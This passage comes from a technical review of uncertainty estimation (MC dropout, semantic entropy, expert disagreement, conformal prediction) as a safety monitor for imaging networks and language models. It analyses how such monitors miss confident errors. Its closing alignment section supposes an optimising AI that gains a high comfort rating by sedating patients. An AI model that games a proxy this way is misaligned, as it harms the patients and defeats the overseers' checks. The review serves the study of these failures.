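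### Calibration on mathematics questions

Ma and colleagues tested five open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on about 2,000 questions. They compared dropout with two cheaper sources of confidence. One is the average probability of all the tokens in the response. The other is self-assessment, in which the model judges its own answer and the score is the probability of "True" as a share of the probabilities of "True" and "False". The table gives the expected calibration error for GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, and the harder GSMHard:

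| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Token probability | Self-assessment | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 82% | 0.053 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| | GSMHard | 35% | 0.457 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 78% | 0.124 | 0.055 | 0.108 |
| | GSMHard | 26% | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.078 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSM8K | 65% | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.168 |
| | GSMHard | 32% | 0.588 | 0.634 | 0.102 |
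| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSM8K | 96% | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| | GSMHard | 81% | 0.144 | 0.183 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSM8K | 94% | 0.035 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| | GSMHard | 70% | 0.266 | 0.285 | 0.188 |

Dropout was the best calibrated method for every model on GSMHard, but only for DeepSeek-R1-8B on GSM8K. On SVAMP, token probabilities were always better calibrated than dropout.

These results depend heavily on the drop rate, which Ma and colleagues chose separately for each model and set of questions by trying three values on 100 examples with known answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the calibration errors on those examples were:

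| Drop rate | GSM8K | GSMHard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.159 | 0.308 |
| 0.15 | 0.510 | 0.143 |
| 0.20 | 0.576 | 0.141 |

Ma and colleagues suggest that harder questions may need stronger disturbance to produce useful variation. Another explanation is that a higher drop rate lowers confidence on all questions, which improves calibration on a set where most answers are wrong. If the model were about 66% confident on both sets at a rate of 0.10, and a little over 20% confident on both at 0.20, the errors would be close to those in the table. Dropout would then be well calibrated on GSMHard without distinguishing hard questions from easy ones.

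The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), gives some support to this explanation. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy would score 0.145 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. Token probability did better, at 0.131, and dropout did worse, at 0.182. The published figures imply that dropout did worse than this constant forecast in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. Poor calibration also raises the Brier score, so dropout may still rank right answers above wrong ones to some extent, but Ma and colleagues did not report an AUROC.

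Holding the text fixed across passes also hides some errors. If the written reasoning ends with "8 − 7 = 2", the model will give "2" as its final answer under nearly any dropout mask. The passes can agree on the answer because they all start from the same mistake.

### Unstable and stable false answers

An unstable false answer changes between runs. For example, a model asked for the year of a treaty might answer 1839, then 1852, then 1847. A stable false answer is the same in every run. It is the text equivalent of a bias, which the spread between runs cannot measure.

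Most tests of stability use sampling instead of dropout. A language model normally draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so its answers can vary without dropout. If a wrong answer has a probability of 90%, five samples will all give that answer 59% of the time, rising to 90% of the time if its probability is 98%.

Sampled answers vary with the entropy of a single run, which dropout's mutual information leaves out. If a model gave two years equal probability under every mask, its sampled answers would vary but there would be no dropout disagreement, as with the undecided pixel described earlier. Evidence about one measure therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other.

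### Wrong with high certainty

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident mistakes on questions that a model could answer. They kept general-knowledge questions that the model answered correctly in six short tests, then asked them again after different introductions. One introduction imitated a child asking for help with a school project, and the other described two students taking a test. The model then answered some of the questions incorrectly.

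The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. To calculate semantic entropy, they sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the probability spread over the groups. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

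That range leaves out questions the model could not answer, so it is not the share of all errors made with high certainty. The threshold for "high certainty" could also be low. For the basic Mistral model with the child's introduction, it was a probability of only 0.5, and about 20% of the wrong answers passed it. The version trained to follow instructions is a stronger example, since about 20% of its wrong answers had a probability of 0.9 or more.

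The confident mistakes recurred more than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues counted the questions that a model got confidently wrong after both introductions, as a share of those it got confidently wrong after at least one. When they measured confidence by token probability, the share was 18% to 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for same-sized random groups of wrong answers. They also used uncertainty to decide which answers to withhold, and missed the most hallucinations when they measured it by the variety of sampled answers.

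Simhi and colleagues did not test dropout. If masks shift the logits only slightly, an answer with a probability of 98% will vary little across dropout passes because the softmax is saturated, and dropout will miss the same mistakes. But in the work of Ma and colleagues, single passes stayed sharp while their average became less certain, so masks can shift the logits considerably. It is unknown whether they shift wrong answers more than right ones. Running dropout on the questions Simhi and colleagues used would settle this.

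### Errors that rephrasing can correct

All of the mistakes that Simhi and colleagues studied disappear with a plainer prompt. Kim, Gal and colleagues separate such recoverable errors from persistent ones in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026). They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings. An error is recoverable if any version gets the right answer, and persistent if none does and no answer expresses doubt. They call a persistent error a "confabulation", which is almost the opposite of the word's earlier sense of a claim that changes with the random seed.

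Kim and colleagues labelled the errors twice, the second time adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know". They also tested seven hallucination detectors based on various kinds of uncertainty, none of them dropout:

| | Persistent | Recoverable | Doubt expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, no invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, with invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |
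| Missed by detectors, no invitation | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Missed by detectors, with invitation | 50% | 36% | 31% |

The invitation turned most persistent errors into expressions of doubt, which a user can see without a detector. The detectors missed half of the few that remained. Their miss rates varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, so the averages are rough. Kim and colleagues count an answer as confident if it contains no words of doubt, so the 36% in the first row is not a share of errors made with high probability.

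Persistent errors need not be stable. A model could give a different wrong year for every paraphrase, and repeated runs would then reveal that something was wrong. A recoverable error can be very stable under one wording, so rephrasing the question may expose it when repeating the question would not. But a few attempts may not be enough. For the typical recoverable question, only 17% of the paraphrases got the right answer from Gemma, and 13% from Llama. With a 15% chance each time, five independent attempts would all fail 44% of the time.

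Detectors that read a model's internal state found persistent errors more often than recoverable ones. Detectors that relied on expressed doubt were worst at finding persistent errors, as expected when the text expresses no doubt.

### Disagreement between experts

Some language models contain a possible internal substitute for repeated runs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, treat disagreement between the chosen experts as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, by analogy with a deep ensemble. If the router gives expert *i* the probability *g*ᵢ and the expert's output is *e*ᵢ, the agreement is

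$$\phi=\sum_i\sum_j g_i\,g_j\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

The cosine is 1 when two outputs point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The score needs only one pass, so it avoids the repeated passes that make dropout slow.

The experts are only loosely analogous to an ensemble, because members of an ensemble all learn the same task, whereas experts learn to divide the work. Their outputs may therefore differ even when the model is right. The score also combines the experts' agreement with the probability the router assigns to them. If the chosen experts' outputs match perfectly, the score is 0.6² = 0.36 when they receive 60% of the router's probability and 0.9² = 0.81 when they receive 90%.

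Fonseca and colleagues tested the score and several others on five sets of questions, using another language model to label the false answers. The average AUROC for whole answers was:

| Score | OLMoE-1B-7B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between experts | 0.397 | 0.717 |
| Entropy of the router | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Semantic entropy from five samples | 0.770 | 0.584 |
| Classifier using many internal scores | 0.882 | 0.912 |

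Router entropy and agreement between experts each scored above 0.5 in one model and below 0.5 in the other, so a rule that worked for one model would have been worse than chance for the other. The classifier did much better because it learned from labelled examples how to combine the scores in each model. Even so, Fonseca and colleagues note that detectors of this kind tend to assign low uncertainty to false claims that a model repeats from its training data.

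### Damaged images and rising confidence

Vision-language models answer questions about images, so they can be tested in a way closer to the earlier tests on missing structure. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models 849 multiple-choice questions and damaged each image in 19 ways, such as blur, noise and bad weather, at five levels of severity. They compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options for the clean and damaged images, without using dropout.

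They recorded changes in two quantities. The first is entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, which is higher when the distribution is flatter. The second is the gap between the highest probability and the outcome, again scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct option 40% on the clean image and the others 30%, 20% and 10%. On the blurred image, it gives a wrong option 85% and each of the others 5%. The model has become wrong and more confident, so entropy falls from 0.92 to 0.42 and the gap grows from 0.60 to 0.85.

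Over about a million comparisons, the results were:

| | Flatter distribution | Sharper distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Larger gap between confidence and outcome | 28.4% | 22.6% |
| Smaller gap | 23.7% | 13.4% |

The remaining 12% were on the boundary between groups. Damage flattened the distribution more often than it sharpened it, but in over a fifth of cases the distribution became sharper and confidence matched the outcome less well. Most of these cases are probably wrong answers given with more confidence, although the measured gap between confidence and outcome can also grow when a wrong answer changes to a weakly supported right one. Sui and colleagues chose questions whose answers were sensitive to damage, so these percentages don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

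When damage turned a right answer into a wrong one, entropy rose by 0.106 on average, which is a useful warning. But on questions where Gemma3 lost the right answer and did not recover it as the damage increased, its distributions became sharper on average, while those of most other models became flatter. As with the CT artefacts described earlier, a user with only the damaged image could not tell how much the entropy had changed.

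## Using dropout uncertainty as a safety monitor

A safety monitor raises an alarm when a person should check a network's output. To use dropout spread this way, a hospital has to set a threshold before the new scans arrive and know roughly what share of errors will fall below it. The number of alarms also has to rise with the number of errors. Referring the most uncertain 20% of scans to a doctor doesn't meet this last requirement, because it produces 200 alarms per 1,000 scans whether the network got 10 of them wrong or 500.

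### How alarms can fall while more errors go unnoticed

The numbers in this example are invented. A network processes 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong, with 60 hallucinations and 40 erasures. The monitor flags 80% of the hallucinations, 5% of the erasures and 10% of the right answers. After the hospital buys a new scanner, the network still gets 100 scans wrong, but with 20 hallucinations and 80 erasures.

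| | Scans, old scanner | Alarms | Missed errors | Scans, new scanner | Alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 60 | 48 | 12 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Erasures | 40 | 2 | 38 | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| Right answers | 900 | 90 | – | 900 | 90 | – |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 50 | 1,000 | 110 | 80 |

The monitor now misses 80 errors instead of 50, even though alarms fall by about a fifth. A hospital that counted only alarms would wrongly think the network had improved. The flag rates are extreme, but the pattern matches the leaf experiment, in which dropout located most invented veins and gave little warning of missing ones.

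Someone would have to check unflagged scans to notice the change. With the old scanner, 50 of the 860 unflagged scans are wrong, and with the new one, 80 of 890. A random sample of 200 unflagged scans would contain about 12 errors before the change and 18 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The hospital can't fix the monitor simply by flagging low spread instead of high, even though wrong answers sometimes have lower uncertainty than right ones, as in the cough detector. With the new scanner, the reversed rule would catch 80 errors but raise 890 alarms. Only 9% of the flagged scans would be wrong, compared with 10% of scans chosen at random. Low spread would become a sign of error only if hallucinations made up less than one in 15 errors. Even if every error were an erasure, just 10.5% of the flagged scans would be wrong. Whether to flag high or low spread therefore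 depends on the mix of errors, which the hospital doesn't know unless it already has the correct answers.

### When withholding uncertain answers helps

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) works out when selective prediction makes a program more accurate. The program accepts only predictions whose confidence meets a threshold. With dropout, confidence could be any score that falls as the spread rises.

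Suppose the threshold rises from *a* to *b*. Let *A*(*a*) and *A*(*b*) be the accuracy of the accepted predictions at each threshold, and *A*(*a*, *b*) the accuracy of those with confidence between the two. If a share *w* of the predictions accepted at *a* are still accepted at *b*, then

$$A(a)=w\,A(b)+(1-w)\,A(a,b)$$

Raising the threshold therefore lowers accuracy exactly when the predictions it removes are more accurate than those it keeps. Doku calls a range of confidence where this happens an "inversion zone". The theorem states that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if there are no inversion zones. There are none if a more confident prediction is always at least as likely to be right as a less confident one, but this condition is stricter than necessary.

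Erasures could create an inversion zone by giving wrong answers the lowest spread. In this invented example, many of the most confident outputs have lost a lesion:

| Confidence | Scans | Accuracy in this group | Accuracy if the program accepts this group and those above it in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 80% | 80% |
| Medium | 500 | 95% | 90.7% |
| Low | 300 | 70% | 84.5% |

Withholding the low group improves accuracy from 84.5% to 90.7%. Withholding the medium group as well lowers it to 80%.

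Doku acknowledges that the mathematics is simple and presents the theorem mainly as a check to run on labelled data before deployment. In one test, a model predicted film ratings, and the number of earlier ratings served as the measure of confidence. For new users, withholding the quarter of predictions whose films had the fewest earlier ratings reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012, and the error fell with each increase in the share withheld. For ratings from a later period, withholding 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding a quarter raised it to 1.035.

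Both tests involved distribution shift, but only the shift over time broke the condition, because a large number of old ratings is weak evidence of whether someone's taste has since changed. Dropout spread could fail similarly if it mostly reflects output size while the errors come from a new scanner, although Doku did not test dropout.

Updating the thresholds using recent ratings didn't help. With 15% of predictions withheld, the average error was 1.032 with updated thresholds and 1.028 with fixed ones. A new threshold cannot correct a score that ranks the predictions in the wrong order. Disagreement among five separately trained models worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001, although the error rose slightly once during the decline. Most of the evidence about drift comes from this one collection of ratings.

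A monitor can also pass Doku's check and still be unsafe. In the scanner example, withholding the flagged scans raises accuracy from 90% to 94.2% with the old scanner and to 91.0% with the new one. Neither case has an inversion between flagged and unflagged scans, yet the monitor misses 95% of the erasures with the new scanner. Because the theorem concerns overall accuracy, the hallucinations the monitor catches can hide the erasures it misses. The theorem also covers only the direction of change and sets no minimum accuracy. In a test on 10,000 hospital stays, Doku found no inversions across five bands of confidence, but at a threshold of 0.4 the program assigned only 64% of the accepted patients to the correct care pathway.

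### Thresholds on new data

Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, examined whether a given confidence value means the same thing on different data. They tested seven networks that build three-dimensional scenes from photographs. These networks learn a confidence *C* for every pixel during training instead of using dropout. For a pixel with error *e*, the training loss is

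$$C\,e-\alpha\log C$$

where *α* is a constant. The loss is smallest at *C* = *α*/*e*, so *α*/*C* can serve as the predicted error. Several programs built on these networks discard every point below a fixed confidence.

The networks' confidence ranked errors fairly well, with a median rank correlation of 0.43 between predicted and actual error within an image. But the actual error was typically 2.4 times the predicted error, and the gap was widest where the networks were most confident. For one network, MASt3R, actual errors were about twice the prediction in the least confident group of pixels and 15 times in the most confident group. The ranking also failed on some images. The correlation was negative on more than 8% of images in half of the 168 combinations of network, data set and output, and on 44% in the worst combination.

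Deng and colleagues corrected the predicted errors with a two-constant formula. Fitting the constants on other data sets reduced the typical gap from a factor of 2.4 to 1.35. When they fitted the constants on part of the same data set, the intervals contained the true position about 90% of the time overall, as intended, but coverage was still more than five percentage points off in about two-thirds of individual scenes. Similarly, a hospital's dropout threshold could be right on average for a new scanner but wrong for many of its patients.

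Disagreement between sampled outputs did no better. One network in the audit produced ten different predictions for each photograph, much as dropout does. Its 90% intervals contained the true value for only 17% to 41% of pixels.

### Checking an image against the measurements

If every dropout run leaves out a lesion, the scanner's raw data may still show that something was there. Gätzner and Kirschner (2026), in *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography*, use this idea in a test for CT images. A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body at a series of angles and counts the photons that come out. The test has three steps:

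1. Before each new angle, reconstruct an image from the earlier measurements and use it to predict the next photon counts.
2. Add up the negative log-probabilities of the actual counts under these predictions. Call the total *β*.
3. For the finished image *x*, calculate the negative log-probability *L*(*x*) of all the counts, and reject the image if *L*(*x*) > *β* + log(1/*δ*).

With *δ* = 0.05, the last term is 3.0. The true image then has at most a 5% chance of being rejected, if the model of the scanner's physics is correct. This limits false alarms but not the number of bad images that pass.

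The test is more likely to catch an erasure when the lesion has a stronger effect on the photon counts. Suppose ten rays cross a lesion, and each delivers 950 photons on average instead of the 1,000 expected without it. Leaving out the lesion raises *L*(*x*) by about 12.7 on average. This is well above 3.0, but the image may still pass because *β* also allows for mistakes in the earlier reconstructions. At a tenth of the X-ray dose, the increase is only about 1.3, so the test would probably miss the erasure.

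Some errors leave the measurements unchanged at any dose. In the earlier two-pixel example, a reconstruction that puts the bright pixel in the wrong place and one that erases the difference between the pixels would both pass a check against the measurement.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* proves that if a method always produces realistic images that agree with the measurements, any false detail it adds can be no larger than the greatest difference between realistic images that the scanner cannot distinguish. Developers can estimate this limit without knowing the true image. The paper also proves that if such a method produces very similar images every time, it must get some small details wrong. Close agreement between runs can therefore be a reason for suspicion where the measurements leave real ambiguity.

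A second, independent scan can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. The paper reproduces MRI scans of two patients from a clinical evaluation of a commercial method for faster scanning. The faster scans showed new marks in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for disease, but other scans from the same examinations showed that there were no lesions.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also measure how far a new input is from the training data, usually by comparing the network's internal features. This could flag a scan from an unfamiliar machine even if every dropout mask gives the same answer. This distance was the most useful warning sign in the cough study, but it would probably have missed the malignant skin lesions whose features were close to those of benign ones.

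Xu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction*, propose a related score. They trained a network to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in retinal photographs. Two further networks then tried to rebuild each photograph, one from the features in the classifier's last block of layers and one from those in the block before. The score is the total difference between the two rebuilt photographs. The table gives the AUROC for separating images in other collections from images like those in training:

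| Other collection | Reconstruction difference | MC dropout | Entropy of a single prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs, PAPILA | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Retinal photographs, ACRIMA | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Skin lesions | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Everyday photographs | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The advantage over dropout was largest on PAPILA. This test matters most in practice because an eye clinic is more likely to receive retinal photographs from a different camera than pictures of skin. Much of the advantage came from rebuilding the image, since comparing a single network's rebuilt image with the original photograph was enough to reach 0.86 on PAPILA.

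These figures measure how well the score detects foreign images, not whether the classifier was wrong about them. The score may also miss erasures. If the classifier has discarded a small lesion before its second-last block, neither rebuilt photograph will contain it, so the difference between them could be small. Comparing a rebuilt photograph with the original would reveal the missing lesion, but it would also flag the loss of harmless detail that the classifier had no reason to keep. Xu and colleagues designed their score to avoid those false alarms.

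### Using different programs instead of different masks

Dropout masks share one network's mistakes, and separately trained copies often share the mistakes in their training data. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues, 2026) combined three programs that outline the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Two are neural networks, and the third matches each new scan to a library of labelled scans. Their training data also came from different groups of patients.

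The researchers averaged the programs' probabilities and used the predictive entropy to find failed outlines, defined as those with a Dice score below 0.82. For each data set, they set a threshold using 30% of the outlines and tested it on the rest. The monitor caught 91.7% of the failures, and 44.2% of the outlines it flagged were failures. For every 100 outlines, it would flag about 35 for a doctor to review, and roughly 15 of those would be failures.

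Mutual information, which measures only the disagreement between programs, was less useful, catching 83% of the failures. When Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues defined failure by the outline's distance from the true border, mutual information caught 55.6% and entropy caught 88.9%.

These are some of the most practical figures for a monitor, because the researchers fixed the threshold before the test. But they had reference outlines for only 59 patients, and the published rates suggest the test contained about 14 failures, so one more miss would lower the detection rate by about seven percentage points. They also did not run MC dropout for comparison.

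All three programs can still erase the same structure. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues calculated entropy only within the area that at least one program had marked, plus a margin of one voxel. If all three programs left out the same part of the hippocampus, any of that part beyond the margin would not affect the score. Doyle's tests under milder shift showed that disagreement between separately trained models is not always better than dropout.

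### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a network's past errors to put an interval around each new prediction. With 99 calibration cases for which the true values are known, a 90% interval takes three steps:

1. Calculate the size of the error in each calibration case.
2. Find the 90th smallest error, *q*.
3. For a new case, report the prediction plus or minus *q*.

The interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time if the calibration and test cases are exchangeable, meaning that the data would be just as probable in any other order. This holds even for a poor network. Unlike dropout spread, the interval also reflects errors that every dropout run repeats, because step 1 compares the predictions with the truth.

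However, the 90% target is an average over all cases. In the scanner example, 90% of the network's answers are right, so intervals that covered every right answer and no wrong ones would still meet the target.

Some versions divide each calibration error by an uncertainty score, which makes the interval wider where the model is less certain. If the score were dropout spread, the intervals would be too narrow where the model makes a large error but the spread is small. Suppose calibration gave a multiplier of 2.5 in the earlier vein example. The interval for the missing vein (output 0.1, spread 0.05) would end at 0.225, far below its true brightness of 1. The interval for the invented vein (output 0.9, spread 0.45) would include the true value of 0.

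In *Know When the Equation Is Wrong*, Cham, Tama and Wang (2026) show that prediction intervals can lose coverage when exchangeability fails. They used language models to find equations that fit scientific data, then tested the equations on inputs outside the range of the training data. Ordinary 90% intervals covered about 90% of the true values within that range but only 63% to 67% outside it. Scaling the intervals by the disagreement among up to 24 equations that fitted the data well raised coverage outside the range to between 91% and 96%.

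The equations could fit the same data and still give different predictions beyond it, so their disagreement grew where the predictions became less reliable. Dropout masks don't always produce such varied predictions, as the flat spread in gaps between data clusters showed. Disagreement between equations wasn't always a reliable guide either. With the best search method, scaling improved coverage on 60 of the 109 problems and reduced it on 12. For equations from an older method without language models, coverage rose from 37% to only 76%.

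*CHEM* (Li and Rosellon-Inclan, 2025) applies conformal methods to hallucinations in images. It breaks each image into patterns of different sizes and directions and estimates how much false detail each part may contain. This could be more informative about a thin vessel than an interval for each pixel, but the calibration images still have to resemble the new ones.

Choosing calibration images that look similar to the new one may not be enough. Deng and colleagues tried four published refinements that give more weight to such images. None increased the share of scenes with the right coverage, because scenes with similar confidence values could have very different errors.

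### A test with known structures

Each of these methods needs the same test as dropout, because average accuracy or coverage does not reveal how many erasures it misses. Researchers can measure this by adding known structures to images and deleting others:

1. Choose the drop rate, the number of runs, the uncertainty score and the threshold on development data. State the highest acceptable miss rate, and change nothing afterwards.
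2. Add vessels or lesions of different sizes and strengths to true images, simulate the measurements that a scanner would record, and run the network on them. Any added structure that the network leaves out is an erasure.
3. Delete real structures from other images and do the same. If the network draws a structure that is no longer there, it is a hallucination.
4. Record the uncertainty at the location of every erasure and hallucination, including places where the network drew nothing, and at similar locations that it got right.
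5. Repeat the test at several levels of distribution shift, such as a weaker signal or a different scanner.
6. For each type of error and each level of shift, report the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error, with its sign, and the share of errors that the fixed threshold missed.

The scores should be the values a user would see, not absolute changes in uncertainty like those in the CT tests of Oala and colleagues. The results should also include the entropy of a single ordinary prediction, since dropout runs often add little to it.

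Adding artificial structures makes it practical to measure a low miss rate. If a monitor catches all of 59 independent erasures, researchers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such erasures. At the hypothetical example's rate of 40 erasures per 1,000 scans, finding 59 natural ones would take about 1,500 scans with known answers. But artificial lesions may be easier or harder to reconstruct than real ones, so researchers would still need some natural errors for comparison.

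A hospital could keep running the test on copies of recent scans. In the scanner example, the network would start leaving out more of the added structures, which would reveal the problem even though there were fewer alarms.

Even a good result would not show that doctors miss fewer lesions when they use the monitor. Doku used only stored data and calls a randomised online experiment the ultimate test. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues also used stored scans, so they could not measure whether reviewers would correct the flagged outlines or trust the rest too much. A prospective trial could randomly assign new scans to review with or without the monitor and compare the remaining errors.

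### Uncertainty in AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Some researchers in the field have hoped to use uncertainty estimates as error bars on a system's judgements of how good an outcome would be. The system could then ask people about the cases it was least sure of and correct for the "optimiser's curse", the tendency of the highest-rated option to be overrated. If ten plans are all worth 5 and each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest rating will average about 6.5.

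A more ambitious hope is that dropout uncertainty can show where a learned concept stops being valid. Suppose a medical system has an internal feature that was high in training whenever patients were comfortable. If the system searches for treatments that raise this feature, it may find one that leaves patients too sedated to complain. High uncertainty about that treatment could be a signal to stop the search and have a doctor review the treatment.

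Dropout spread is a weak basis for a safety monitor because every mask perturbs the same learned concept. If the network has learned to treat silence as comfort, every run may rate a sedated patient as comfortable. Searching for the best option makes the problem worse, since it favours any mistake that combines a high rating with low uncertainty. Smith and Gal's adversarial images, which had lower entropy than ordinary photographs, show that a search can find such mistakes.

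Separately trained networks might disagree about the sedated patient, but only if they had learned different concepts of comfort. Their disagreement would not reflect uncertainty about the training data or method they shared. There is also no agreed set of correct answers about human values, so researchers would have trouble measuring a monitor's miss rate or collecting the calibration cases that conformal prediction requires.
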